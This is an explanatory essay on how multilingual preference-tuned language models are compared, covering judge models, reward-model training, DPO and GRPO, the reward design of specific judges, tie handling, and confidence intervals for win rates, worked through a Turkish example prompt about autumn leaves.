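# Judge Models and Win Rates in the Evaluation of Multilingual Preference-Tuned Language Models

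## What does it mean to say that one multilingual model beats another?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. To find out whether a new version of a model answers people better than an old one, developers usually give both versions the same questions and have a judge pick the better answer to each. The win rate is the share of questions on which the judge picks the new version's answer. Researchers call the version being tested the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. They compare it with a baseline, which is often the same model before its last stage of training. The judge used to be a person. Lambert (2025) recounts in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the benchmarks of the first chatbot years replaced human evaluators with models such as GPT-4 because this was a cheaper way to apply human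 standards at scale.

### One question in Turkish

A model that serves many languages needs such a contest in each of them. In *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) ran one in each of 23 languages. Their models are long out of date, but their procedure is still the usual one. The baseline was Aya 23 8B, an open multilingual model with eight billion parameters from Cohere's research arm. The policies were copies of that model that the team had trained further.

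Suppose the question is "Yapraklar sonbaharda neden renk değiştirir?" (Why do leaves change colour in autumn?). The policy explains in four easy sentences that the green pigment breaks down and the yellow beneath it shows through, while the baseline gives the same facts in stiff Turkish that reads like a translation. A script pastes the question and both answers into a template, labels the answers A and B in random order, and sends everything to the judge, OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo. The template is in English, with the name of the language filled in. Under its criteria, a good answer is in Turkish, does what the question asks, makes sense factually and semantically, and is grammatical and fluent. The judge writes one sentence comparing the answers and then names A, B or a tie. Here the policy would probably win because its answer is more fluent.

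The script does the same for 200 held-out Turkish questions, which the policy never saw in training. Dang and colleagues report that one of the tuned models had 54.5% wins, 10% ties and 35.5% losses in Turkish, or 109, 20 and 71 questions. The script then repeats the comparison in the other 22 languages. The same model's win rate ranged from 49.0% in Dutch to 62.0% in Hindi, with an average of 53.4%. The model was ahead even in Dutch, because it lost only 41.0% of the questions and tied the rest.

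The claim that "the tuned model beats Aya 23 8B in Turkish" is therefore fairly narrow. The 54.5% means that GPT-4-Turbo, under one set of instructions, more often picked the tuned model's answers to 200 questions of general interest. The questions were machine-translated from an English collection called Dolly-15k. Professional annotators corrected the Arabic, French, Hindi, Russian and Spanish translations, but not the Turkish ones. The test set was also built to avoid questions that mention particular cultures or places. The result doesn't show whether a Turkish user who wants help with a letter to the tax office would notice a difference between the models.

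### How the policy comes to differ from the baseline

After its first training on raw text, a model can only continue text. Lambert gives the example of a large untuned model that received the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied the right name and then ran on into scraps of web pages about gambling law and plant breeders' rights. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model prompts with good answers and train it to reproduce those answers word by word, so that it learns to answer a question instead of continuing the text. Preference tuning usually comes next. It uses preference data, which consists of prompts with two or more answers and a label marking the better answer. The model learns from whole answers, and it learns what to avoid as well as what to imitate. The label is relative, so it is informative even when both answers are wrong. Aya 23 8B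 made a good baseline because it had gone through supervised fine-tuning but not preference tuning, so any difference between it and the policy was the effect of the preference tuning.

Four ways of using preferences recur in this field. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced one of them, direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO works offline, training the model on a fixed set of labelled answer pairs. It raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, and the model generates no new answers during tuning.

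In online methods, the model being trained, called the policy, writes new answers throughout training, and they are scored by a reward model, which is a judge trained on preference data. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) applied one such method, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), to language models. The policy writes several answers to each prompt, and training compares each answer's score with the average score of the others. Answers that score above that average become more probable. Dang and colleagues used two answers per prompt, so each was compared only with the other. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) also compares each answer's score with those of its group, and in its standard form divides the result by the spread of those scores. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) notes that GRPO does not need the second network, typically as large as the policy,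 that an older method, PPO, uses to estimate how good an answer should be.

Best-of-n reranking leaves the model unchanged and selects among its answers: the model writes n answers, a reward model scores them, and the user sees the top one. A best-of-n win rate therefore measures the model and the reward model together.

The training methods share a further ingredient, a penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point. In the online methods, training maximises not the bare reward but

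reward − β × log(probability of the answer under the policy ÷ its probability under the starting model),

where β is a number that the developers choose. If tuning has made an answer ten times as probable as it was, the logarithm is about 2.3, and with the β of 0.01 that Dang and colleagues chose for RLOO the answer forfeits 0.023 of its reward. Over a long answer the ratio multiplies up word by word, and the deduction grows accordingly. The average of that logarithm over the policy's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. DPO has no explicit reward to subtract from, but its formula contains the same comparison with the starting model and the same β.

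The penalty limits how far the policy can change, even when its reward is rising, because the reward is only a stand-in for what people like. Ahmadian and colleagues call the penalty crucial because a model that optimizes the reward without it loses coherence. Rafailov and colleagues add that a reward model is accurate only on the sort of text it learned from, so its scores mean little once the policy's outputs are very different from that text. The penalty also preserves variety, since a policy trained without it can end up producing only a few high-scoring answers.

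### The two jobs of a judge and the three kinds of grader

A judge can supply the training signal or grade the finished model. The autumn leaves example showed only grading. In the study by Dang and colleagues, a reward model from Cohere supplied the training signal by labelling the pairs used in DPO and scoring the fresh answers in RLOO. The team deliberately used a different model for grading. A policy can learn a judge's quirks over thousands of training examples, and the same judge would then count those quirks as quality.

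Using two models does not make the grades fully independent, though. The team compared how Cohere's reward model and GPT-4-Turbo ranked answers from two other models, using 512 random samples per language. The rankings agreed 87.3% of the time on average over the 23 languages, and 84.4% of the time in Turkish. This is some evidence that the reward model's rankings were not unusual, but no evidence that either model ranks answers as Turkish readers would, because two models that learned from similar text can make the same mistakes.

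The grader can be a reward model, a larger general model or a person. Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) used all three in *Reuse Your Rewards*, which tested whether a reward model trained on preferences in one language could guide the tuning of a model in another. This would help where preference data are missing. They graded the results with a reward model trained on human judgements in the target language. Because such models have their own biases, the researchers also prompted two much larger general models, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2-L, to compare each tuned model's answers with those of the same model after supervised fine-tuning only. Self-described native or advanced speakers made the same comparison.

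These graders differ in price and in the basis for their judgements. A reward model usually gives each answer a number without reasons, and its scoring depends on the preference data it was trained on. A general model can explain its choice and declare a tie, but it may never have been trained on a judgement by a speaker of the language in question. Speakers' preferences are what the other graders are meant to predict, though speakers disagree with one another, and someone from one region may misjudge a neighbouring region's dialect. Speakers are also expensive, and Wu and colleagues could afford them for only some pairs of languages. They collected 250 comparisons per pair for the models tuned by reinforcement learning and 100 for best-of-n, so the human results had wider margins of error.

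### Why judge models are tempting outside English, and hard to check there

Some tasks need no judge because they have a right answer, such as doing a sum or naming the president. Lambert contrasts these with a request he made to two chatbots in 2025 for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. Both wrote one, and there is no answer key for deciding which is better. The question about leaves lies in between. An answer can get the facts wrong, but two correct answers can still differ in clarity and in how natural the Turkish sounds.

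A person or a model has to compare the answers to open-ended questions, and the number of comparisons grows with the number of languages. Dang and colleagues tested eight tuned models against Aya 23 8B on 200 questions in each of 23 languages, which required 36,800 verdicts, not counting comparisons with other developers' models. Human grading would require a separate group of graders for each language, and trained annotators are scarce for many of the world's languages. Researchers can save time by using GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, with the same template for all 23 languages.

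Judge models are attractive when people who read a language are hard to find, but testing a judge requires comparing its verdicts with those of the same people. Without an answer key, little else can take their place. The judge is also a language model, so it is likely to have a poor grasp of languages with little text to learn from. A better judge is hard to train because high-quality preference data is, according to Dang and colleagues, "virtually non-existent" in many languages.

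*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) surveys 33 papers from the main archive of computational linguistics that used a language model as a judge in many languages or in low-resource ones, meaning languages with little text or labelled data for training. In 23 of the papers, the researchers had compared the judge with human or other trusted labels in at least one language, but not always in the languages that most needed it. One team built a dialogue judge for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese but checked it against human ratings only in English, where the need was smallest. Eight papers reported no check against people or trusted labels, and three of these dealt with low-resource languages, including Nepali and Yorùbá. Fifteen papers used judges from a single model family, so they had no comparison with another developer's model. The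 sample is small and comes from a keyword search of one archive, so the exact shares deserve little weight, but missing checks in low-resource languages are clearly not rare.

An unchecked judge matters more when the contest is close. In Turkish the policy led by 109 questions to 71. If GPT-4-Turbo picked the policy on 19 questions where Turkish readers would have picked the baseline, the readers' score would be 90 to 90. Mistakes in the other direction would cancel some of these, so random errors are less of a danger than errors that lean towards one side. A judge's errors could lean this way if, for instance, it favours longer answers or Turkish that follows English phrasing. Dang and colleagues rely on earlier studies in which judged win rates correlated highly with human evaluation, in English and in multilingual settings. That correlation might not hold for a particular judge in a particular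 language, with two models as close as these.

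## How is a judge trained on preference data?

A judge that favours long answers, or Turkish that follows English phrasing, may have learned that preference in training. What it learns depends on the labelled pairs and on the loss function that scores its predictions about them.

### How votes become a label

Several recent judges were trained on the same set of human labels, which Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia describe in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. The team took prompts from public collections of real chats and had two different models answer each one. Three to five people then independently rated each pair of answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The scale has no zero, so annotators who found the answers equally good still had to favor one. Annotators could also mark both answers invalid, and a single such vote removed the pair.

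Suppose five people vote −2, −2, −1, 1 and 3. The team keeps the three votes closest together, −2, −2 and −1, and rounds their average to −2, meaning the first answer is better. If the closest three votes had spanned more than two points, the team would have discarded the pair. Votes of −1, −1 and 1 average to −0.33, which rounds to zero, a tie. The published data include ties, but the team does not train reward models on them.

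The cleaning leaves 40,476 pairs on which people mostly agreed. These pairs provide a clearer training signal, but the judge trains on fewer close calls. Two versions of the same model often write similar answers, so a comparison between a policy and its baseline may contain many pairs like those the cleaning removed.

### One number per answer

The simplest judge to train on such pairs is a scalar reward model, which outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. Developers usually start from a language model trained with supervised fine-tuning and add a new final layer that outputs this number instead of probabilities for the next word. Wang and colleagues take the number at the end of the answer, after the network has processed all of it.

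The numbers mean nothing at first. Training ties them to the labels through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning scores into the odds of winning a comparison. If r(x, y) is the score for answer y to prompt x, the probability that people prefer answer y₁ to answer y₂ is

P(y₁ preferred) = exp(r(x, y₁)) ÷ [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(d) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−d)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. The training loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer people chose:

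loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

Suppose the reward model gives 1.3 to the easy Turkish answer about autumn leaves and 0.5 to the stiff one. The difference is 0.8, so the model gives the easy answer a probability of σ(0.8), or 0.69, of being preferred. If people did prefer it, the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If they preferred the stiff answer, which had a probability of only 0.31, the loss is 1.17. Training changes the network's weights to reduce the average loss, which pushes the two scores apart when the model was right and towards each other when it was wrong. The push is proportional to the probability the model gave to the answer people rejected, so it is more than twice as strong in the second case. It is close to zero when the model already gives the preferred answer a probability near 1.

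This loss treats "slightly better" and "much better" alike. Wang and colleagues use a scaled version that multiplies each pair's loss by the strength of the preference.

Some datasets have no pairs, only single answers that people rated good or bad. One is Seahorse, a set of rated summaries in six languages, which Wu and colleagues used for their reward models. With z = 1 for a good answer and z = 0 for a bad one, the standard cross-entropy loss is

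loss = −[z log σ(r(x, y)) + (1 − z) log(1 − σ(r(x, y)))].

A score of 0.8 now stands for a 0.69 chance that the answer is good, and the loss is again 0.37 or 1.17, depending on the rating. (In the formula as Wu and colleagues print it, the second term has σ(1 − r) where it should have σ(r). This must be a slip, since it would push the scores of bad answers up.)

### Why average rewards do not compare across languages

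Training on pairs does not determine the overall level of a judge's scores for a prompt, which matters a good deal for multilingual work. The loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Adding 4 to both Turkish scores makes them 5.3 and 4.5, but the difference is still 0.8, so the probability is still 0.69 and the loss is still 0.37. The amount added can be different for every prompt. Rafailov and colleagues state formally that two reward functions whose difference depends only on the prompt predict the same preferences, so no amount of paired data can distinguish them.

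If a policy's answers get an average reward of 4.9 in Dutch and 0.9 in Turkish, the gap could consist entirely of constants that training never determined, so it doesn't show that the policy is better at Dutch. The same applies to a gap between two sets of prompts in one language. In practice one network scores every prompt, so the constants are unlikely to be random, but nothing in the loss makes them equal. Rafailov and colleagues mention that earlier work shifted the rewards to average zero for every prompt, which removes any information the averages might have held.

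This problem does not affect comparisons between two answers to the same prompt, because the constant is in both scores and cancels. A reward model can therefore rank the policy's and the baseline's answers to a given Turkish question and measure the gap in its own units. The constant also cancels in RLOO and GRPO, which only compare answers to the same prompt.

Training a judge on single ratings fixes the zero point of its scores, since zero always means an even chance that a rater would call the answer good. The scores are comparable across languages only if raters were equally strict in each language, which the loss function cannot guarantee.

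### A policy that doubles as a judge

A policy tuned with DPO can also serve as a judge, although DPO trains no separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues take the penalised reward that the online methods maximise and work out which policy would score highest on it. Turned around, their solution gives the reward in terms of that policy:

r(x, y) = β log[probability of y under the policy ÷ probability of y under the starting model] + β log Z(x).

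The last term is very hard to compute because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, so it is another constant that cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. Putting the first term into the Bradley-Terry loss gives the DPO loss, and a policy trained this way defines an implicit reward model.

To judge two answers, a developer computes each one's probability under the tuned policy and under the starting model, without generating any text. Suppose β is 0.1, and tuning has made the easy Turkish answer 20 times as probable as before and the stiff one half as probable. Their implicit rewards are 0.30 and −0.07, up to the shared constant, so the easy answer's chance of being preferred is σ(0.37), or 0.59. The reward depends on how much tuning raised an answer's probability, so an answer that is improbable under both models can still score higher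 than a very probable one.

### Judges that write their verdicts

A generative judge writes out its reasoning and then its verdict. GPT-4-Turbo served as a generative judge in the Turkish contest, with instructions but no special training in judging. In *M-REWARDBENCH*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) compared scalar, implicit and generative judges. They found that the generative judges lost the least accuracy outside English, though these included some of the largest models in the test.

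Training a judge can make it more accurate than instructions alone. Wang and colleagues trained a scalar judge and a generative judge on all their data and tested them on JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is correct. The scalar judge picked the correct answer 68.9% of the time and the generative judge 75.1%. Averaging 32 verdicts per answer raised the generative judge's accuracy to 78.6%. The two judges started from different base models, so the method may not explain the whole difference. The team first tried to build the generative judge from the same model as the scalar one and failed, then succeeded only with a model that already reasoned before answering. A single generative verdict takes more than a hundred times as much computing as a scalar score, which is manageable for a test of a few hundred questions but a serious drawback when a judge must score every answer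 during training.

Developers can train a generative judge by having it imitate good verdicts, by showing it better and worse verdicts on the same pair of answers, or by letting it write verdicts and rewarding the accurate ones. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) used all three methods in turn for *FairJudge*. The middle stage used DPO on pairs of verdicts about answers whose order, length or formatting the team had changed, so that the judge would learn to ignore such changes. The last stage used GRPO and rewarded the judge when its scores for single answers were consistent with its choice between them. On a test set with human labels, their largest judge agreed with those labels 76.8% of the time, compared with 69.6% for the same model before training. Leaving out any one stage lowered agreement by one to three points.

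### The Gnani.AI judge, step by step

*Outside the Purview of the Reward* (Raj, Malik and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that the Indian company Gnani.AI built to supply the reward for a model serving English and eight Indian languages. The team started from a model with 26 billion parameters, about 4 billion of which are active at a time, and trained it with GRPO on 262,834 judging examples. Of these, 72.4% came from the company's own preference data for Indian languages and 27.6% from HelpSteer3. Every pair appears in both presentation orders, so the judge gains no advantage by habitually choosing the first answer.

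The judge reads a conversation and two answers, reasons, and writes three numbers. Two of them are absolute scores, one for each answer. The third is a rank from 1 to 6 that says which answer is better and by how much. The middle of the scale, 3.5, is not a permitted rank, so the judge always takes a side. For each example it writes eight verdicts, and each verdict earns

reward = 4 × [correct side] − 1.2 × H₁.₅(rank error) − 0.6 × [H₁(error in first score) + H₁(error in second score)] − 0.5 × [scores contradict rank].

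Square brackets around words equal 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. H is the Huber loss, which grows with the square of the error for small errors but linearly for large ones, so a few large errors do not dominate the total. For an error of size d and a threshold δ, H is d²/2 when d ≤ δ and δ × (d − δ/2) when d > δ.

Take a Hindi version of the question about leaves. Assume that low ranks favour the first answer and that the label gives a rank of 2, with scores of 4 and 2. The judge writes a rank of 3 and scores of 4 and 3. It has picked the correct side, which earns 4 points. Its rank is off by 1, so H₁.₅ is 0.5 and the deduction is 0.6. The first score is exact and the second is off by 1, which costs another 0.3. The scores and the rank both favour the first answer, so there is no penalty for contradiction, and the verdict earns 3.1 points. Other verdicts on the same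 pair would earn much less:

| Verdict | Correct side | Rank error | Score errors | Contradiction | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 3, scores 4 and 3 | 4 | −0.60 | −0.30 | 0 | 3.10 |
| Rank 3, scores 3 and 4 | 4 | −0.60 | −1.20 | −0.50 | 1.70 |
| Rank 5, scores 3 and 4 | 0 | −4.05 | −1.20 | 0 | −5.25 |
| Text with no readable verdict | – | – | – | – | −8 |

The team limits the reward for a readable verdict to between −6 and 4, so even the worst readable verdict scores higher than one that a script cannot read. The judge therefore cannot raise its reward on hard cases by writing nonsense.

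GRPO then compares the eight verdicts with one another, but Raj and colleagues left out the usual division by the spread of the group's rewards. In most groups, the verdicts agree on which answer is better and differ only by small calibration errors. Dividing by a tiny spread would magnify these errors until they counted as much as the difference between a right and a wrong verdict.

Another term, computed over a whole batch of examples, rewards the judge for using each rank about as often as the labels do. When a pair could plausibly deserve a 1, a 2 or a 3, the judge loses least by giving a 2, and if it does this every time, its verdicts cluster on a few ranks. Raj and colleagues observed this collapse. Their term adds a maximum of 3 points, awarding more the closer the share of each rank in the verdicts is to its share in the labels. They measure the mismatch by total variation distance,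 which is the fraction of verdicts that would have to move to another rank for the shares to agree.

On validation data, the judge learned to pick the right side very quickly:

| Training step | Share of pairs judged correctly | Total variation distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.661 | 0.229 |
| 20 | 0.810 | 0.305 |
| 60 | 0.813 | 0.108 |
| 100 | 0.820 | 0.083 |
| 140 | 0.831 | 0.173 |
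| 160 | 0.812 | 0.156 |

Accuracy levelled off near 0.81 by step 20, when the judge had seen 2,560 examples, about 1% of the total. Calibration had got worse by step 20, with 30% of the verdicts on the wrong ranks in aggregate, but it was best at step 100, with 8%, so the team chose that checkpoint. They describe the later checkpoints as worse on both measures, but accuracy was highest at step 140.

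The choice makes sense for a judge whose scores serve as rewards, because the size of a score then matters as well as its order. A win rate uses only which side is preferred, so a developer who wanted a judge only for grading might have chosen differently, although accuracies as close as 0.82 and 0.83 give little reason to prefer either judge. The total variation distance is also a rough measure of calibration, because a judge could get the shares right and still give the extreme ranks to the wrong pairs. The accuracies cover all the languages together, so they do not show whether the judge is as good in Malayalam as in English.

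### Imitating a larger judge in 72 languages

The Gnani.AI judge always answers in the same format. Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025) wanted a judge that would apply any rubric, or written set of criteria. The models they present in *MR3* learn by imitation instead of reward. The judge receives an instruction, the input, one or more answers and a rubric, then writes its reasoning, a short explanation and a verdict. Depending on the rubric, the verdict is a score for one answer, a choice between two, or a yes or no.

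The researchers collected more than three million examples in 125 languages. Some came from human preference data, including HelpSteer3, and others from tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and safety. Where an example had no rubric, GPT-4.1 wrote one. A strong open model, GPT-OSS-120B, then judged each example in three ways: with English instructions and English reasoning, with instructions in the example's language and English reasoning, and with both in the example's language. The researchers kept an example only if the model reached the correct verdict all three times. They also dropped examples that a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, got right five times out of five, because training on them would add little. From the remaining 441,199 examples, they selected 100,000 in 72 languages, favoring the hard ones.

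The training is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, in which the new judge learns to reproduce the larger model's reasoning and verdict word by word. It starts with the easiest examples because this order worked best in trials. The best resulting judge has 14 billion parameters and averaged 85.0% on four benchmarks of answer pairs, slightly above the 120-billion-parameter model it imitated.

The filter is also the method's weak point, because it removes every example on which the larger model disagrees with the label. Some of those labels are surely wrong, but others may reflect something that speakers of the language notice and the larger model misses, and the judge cannot learn this if those examples are removed. To keep an example, the filter requires the larger model to match the label and to reason in the example's language, which is hardest in the languages where that model is weakest.

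Anugraha and colleagues chose imitation because reinforcement learning worked less well in their trials. Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *MENLO*, a study from Meta in which judges graded two answers from 1 to 5. Imitation lowered a small Qwen model's accuracy at predicting a win, a loss or a tie from 57.1% to 53.7%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 60.0%. The model in *MENLO* imitated grades alone, whereas the judges of Anugraha and colleagues imitated full reasoning. This difference could reconcile the two results, because training on examples without reasoning probably harms a model that is good at reasoning.

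Whitehouse and colleagues used a simpler reward than Gnani.AI's. A judge earned 1 point for each exact grade, half a point for a grade off by one, and 1 point for putting the two answers in the right order, with deductions for unreadable or badly formatted output. When they gave credit for near misses but not for the right order, accuracy on wins, losses and ties fell by almost seven points compared with rewarding exact grades only. A judge can collect half points by grading everything close to the middle, and then it no longer separates the better answer from the worse. The reward for a judge meant to produce win rates therefore has to include the order.

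### What a judge picks up from different kinds of data

A well-designed reward cannot make up for information missing from the labels, and multilingual labels come from only a few kinds of source. HelpSteer3-Preference contains general helpfulness judgements by people fluent in the language. Its multilingual part has 8,063 pairs in 13 languages. Chinese accounts for 30% of the pairs and Indonesian for 2% (about 170 pairs), and none are in Turkish or Hindi. Annotators were instructed to mark down answers in the wrong language, which a judge trained only on English would have little chance to learn.

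Training on the multilingual pairs also changes which answers a judge prefers. Wang and colleagues trained one scalar model on these pairs and another on the English ones, then tested both on RM-Bench, an English benchmark in which the worse answer contains a deliberate error. When both answers were short, both models picked the right one about 85% of the time. When the wrong answer was long and the right one short, the English-trained model's accuracy fell to 59.8%, but the multilingual model's fell only to 78.3%. The multilingual model was much less prone to length bias, the tendency to favour longer answers more than people do.

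Annotators for the multilingual part voted "slightly better" more often, so their labels cluster around a tie, while most English labels are "better" in one direction or the other. This difference shouldn't be attributed to the languages themselves, because a different company supplied the multilingual annotators and the prompts came from an older collection of chats. Wang and colleagues suspect that the cause is either the annotators' training or easier prompts. A judge trained on all the data could learn to treat answers in other languages as differing less in quality than English ones, only because the two groups of annotators had different habits.

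The *MENLO* dataset is smaller and is meant to capture whether an answer reads as if a native speaker had written it, which general helpfulness labels can miss. Whitehouse and colleagues wrote prompt templates with slots for a country or a holiday, and native speakers translated and filled them for 47 language varieties, such as European and Latin American Spanish. At least three people from each variety's region then graded each answer on one of four qualities: fluency, tone, local tone and local factual accuracy. The set has 6,423 pairs, or about 137 per variety. Training a judge on the English pairs alone was not enough for the other varieties. Even training on the full set did little to improve its grading of local factual accuracy, which is unsurprising, since a few thousand grades cannot teach a judge the local facts of every region. The researchers suggest letting the judge search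 for such facts instead.

Machine translation can fill the gaps cheaply by translating the prompts and answers in English preference pairs and keeping the labels. The judge then learns English-speaking annotators' preferences from machine-translated text. Some labels may no longer hold, because an answer chosen for its wit or natural phrasing may lose both in translation. The answers the judge should prefer also contain a great deal of translationese, the unnatural wording typical of translated text. Wu and colleagues compared this approach with applying a reward model trained in one language to answers in another. Across 30 combinations of languages, translation did slightly worse, with an average best-of-n win rate of 57.5% against 58.8%, and it required a new reward model for every language. More recently, *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled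 Information Bottleneck* (2026) fine-tunes a judge on the corpus that Anugraha and colleagues built, to try to remove the preference for translationese.

Finally, a model can do the labelling. This costs little in any language, but a judge trained on such labels inherits the labeller's errors, including any self-preference, the tendency to favour answers from its own model family. Developers now often use models to explain labels from humans or other trusted sources rather than to replace them. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) uses a model with 397 billion parameters to write criteria, a verdict on each criterion and an overall choice for every pair, then discards the pairs where that choice contradicts the existing label. This check catches many of the model's mistakes, but it requires trusted labels, so it does not help with languages that have none.

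## How is a win rate computed from held-out prompts?

A judge model produces one verdict at a time. To combine a few hundred verdicts into a comparison of two models, an evaluator has to choose the prompts, a baseline, a rule for ties and a way of averaging over languages. Some of these choices can change the result more than the preference tuning did.

### From prompts to verdicts

The first step is to pick prompts that the policy did not see in training. In multilingual work, this means holding out each prompt in every language, because a policy trained on the English version of a question has more or less seen the Turkish version too. Dang and colleagues took their training prompts from one collection, ShareGPT, and their test prompts from another, Dolly-15k. Questions from public test sets can also end up in the web text that models learn from. In *JudgeArena*, Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues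 (2026) present software for running judged evaluations and acknowledge that nearly all the benchmarks it supports have this weakness.

Both models then answer every prompt under the same settings. A language model picks each word partly at random, and a setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. Dang and colleagues used a temperature of 0.75 and cut answers off at 512 tokens (words or fragments of words). A second run would produce different answers and therefore some different verdicts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends sampling several answers to each question and averaging their scores. In Miller's example, where answers are right or wrong and questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, two answers per question cut the variance of the final score by a third and four cut it by half. Sampling more answers could never cut it by more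 than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce the noise, because that changes the model under test and can increase the variance.

The evaluator must also choose the judge and its instructions before looking at any results. In *Déjà Vu*, Kreutzer, Briakou and colleagues (2025) compared two open models and separately varied the wording of the judge's prompt, the order of the answers, and the judge itself (GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro). Each change shifted the win rates considerably. The form of the verdict also affects the results. In the default setup of Lushtaku and colleagues, the judge scores each answer from 0 to 10 instead of naming a winner, and they warn that the resulting numbers are not comparable with the published leaderboards for the same benchmarks.

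The judge compares each pair of answers in random order or in both orders. Finally, a script collects the verdicts, computes a result for each language, and combines these results.

### What to do with ties

Suppose a judge compares a policy with its baseline on 200 Turkish prompts and records 104 wins, 74 losses and 22 ties. An evaluator could report any of these numbers:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
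|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 104 ÷ 200 | 52.0% |
| Win-loss margin | (104 − 74) ÷ 200 | 15.0 points |
| Win rate with ties as half a win | (104 + 11) ÷ 200 | 57.5% |
| Win rate with ties dropped | 104 ÷ 178 | 58.4% |

Every row uses the same verdicts, but a reader could take 52% for a nearly even result and 58.4% for a clear lead. When ties are allowed, a model can lead with a plain win rate below 50%, as with the 49% in Dutch, which is why Dang and colleagues also report the win-loss margin.

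Counting a tie as half a win restores 50% as the break-even point, and the score then equals 50% plus half the margin of wins over losses. Dropping the ties also puts break-even at 50%, but it can make a small difference look large. A policy with 18% wins and 12% losses would score 60% with ties dropped, even though the other 70% of the prompts were ties.

The share of ties depends heavily on how alike the two models are. GPT-4-Turbo declared a tie on 10% of the Turkish questions when comparing a model trained by Dang and colleagues with its own starting model, but on only 1% when comparing it with Meta's Llama-3-8B. People seem to declare ties more often. Kreutzer and colleagues examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare the answers of two anonymous models, and found that ties in the six most common languages rose from an average of 29% in 2023 to 40% in 2024. These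 figures are not directly comparable with GPT-4-Turbo's because the models and questions differ, but a judge that almost never declares a tie is probably choosing between many answers that people would call equal.

### How wide is the margin of error?

A different set of 200 Turkish prompts would have given a different margin. To estimate by how much, give each win a score of 1, each tie 0 and each loss −1. The average score is the margin, w − l, where w and l are the shares of wins and losses. The average squared score is w + l, because wins and losses both square to 1. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average, so for n independent prompts

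standard error of the margin = √[(w + l − (w − l)²) ÷ n].

In the example, the standard error is √[(0.52 + 0.37 − 0.15²) ÷ 200], or 0.066. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 2 to 28 points. So the policy is probably ahead, but its lead could be negligible or very large. If ties count as half a win, the same interval is 51% to 64%. The interval accounts only for random variation in the sampled prompts and answers. Correcting for the judge's errors is a separate step that requires human labels.

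The standard error of a win rate shrinks only with the square root of the number of prompts. If about 10% of verdicts are ties, a lead of 5 points needs roughly 1,400 prompts before its 95% confidence interval excludes zero. Kreutzer and colleagues found that most multilingual test sets for open-ended writing have fewer than 500 prompts per language. When they compared Aya Expanse 8B with Qwen2.5 7B, a handful of Hebrew prompts was enough to establish a difference, but 300 Chinese prompts were not.

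The formula fails for very small samples. If a policy wins on all 20 coding prompts in a test set, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the win rate is certain. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT), which justifies the 1.96, when there are fewer than a few hundred data points. A typical test set has close to that many prompts per language, and usually far fewer per category within a language.

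Testing many languages also makes false alarms more likely. Each test at the 95% level has a 5% chance of one, so two equally good models would differ "significantly" in about one language out of 23. Kreutzer and colleagues point to a standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 23 languages, a lead then has to exceed about 3.1 standard errors. The Turkish lead is 2.3 standard errors, so it would not count as significant on its own if the evaluator had searched for languages in which the policy was ahead.

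Evaluators often want to compare two policies that were each tested against the same baseline. In Turkish, two of the models that Dang and colleagues tuned had margins of 19 and 8 points over Aya 23 8B. Each margin has a standard error of 6.6 points, so the 11-point difference between them would have a standard error of 9.3 if the models had been given different prompts. Because the prompts were the same, Miller advises subtracting the two scores prompt by prompt and computing the standard error of those differences. Prompts on which both policies easily beat the baseline then cancel out. If the two policies' scores had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would fall to 6.6. Even then, 200 prompts would not be enough to tell the policies apart.

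### Why 23 translations are not 23 samples

The full test of Dang and colleagues uses 200 prompts in each of 23 languages, which gives 4,600 verdicts per policy. One of their policies had an average margin of 16.4 points. If the verdicts were independent, the standard error would be 1.4 points and the confidence interval would run from about 14 to 19 points.

But the verdicts come from only 200 questions. If the policy is better than the baseline at explaining science, it will probably win on the question about autumn leaves in Turkish, Dutch and Korean. If the English original was vague, every translation is vague too. In the extreme case, where each question got the same verdict in every language, the other 22 languages would add no information, and the standard error would be 6.6 points, the same as for 200 prompts.

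The truth is somewhere in between, and Miller gives a way to calculate it, with all versions of one question forming a cluster. For each question, add up how far its scores in all the languages lie above or below the overall average. Square that sum, add the squares for all the questions, take the square root and divide by the total number of verdicts:

clustered standard error = (1 ÷ n) × √[Σ over questions (Σ over languages (score − average))²].

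When a question's scores mostly deviate in the same direction, the inner sums and the standard error are large. Random deviations largely cancel. Miller applied the clustered formula for a single model's score to MGSM, a set of 250 school maths problems in ten languages. The clustered standard error was 1.62 points, compared with 0.86 for the naive one, so the 2,500 answers were about as informative as 700 independent ones.

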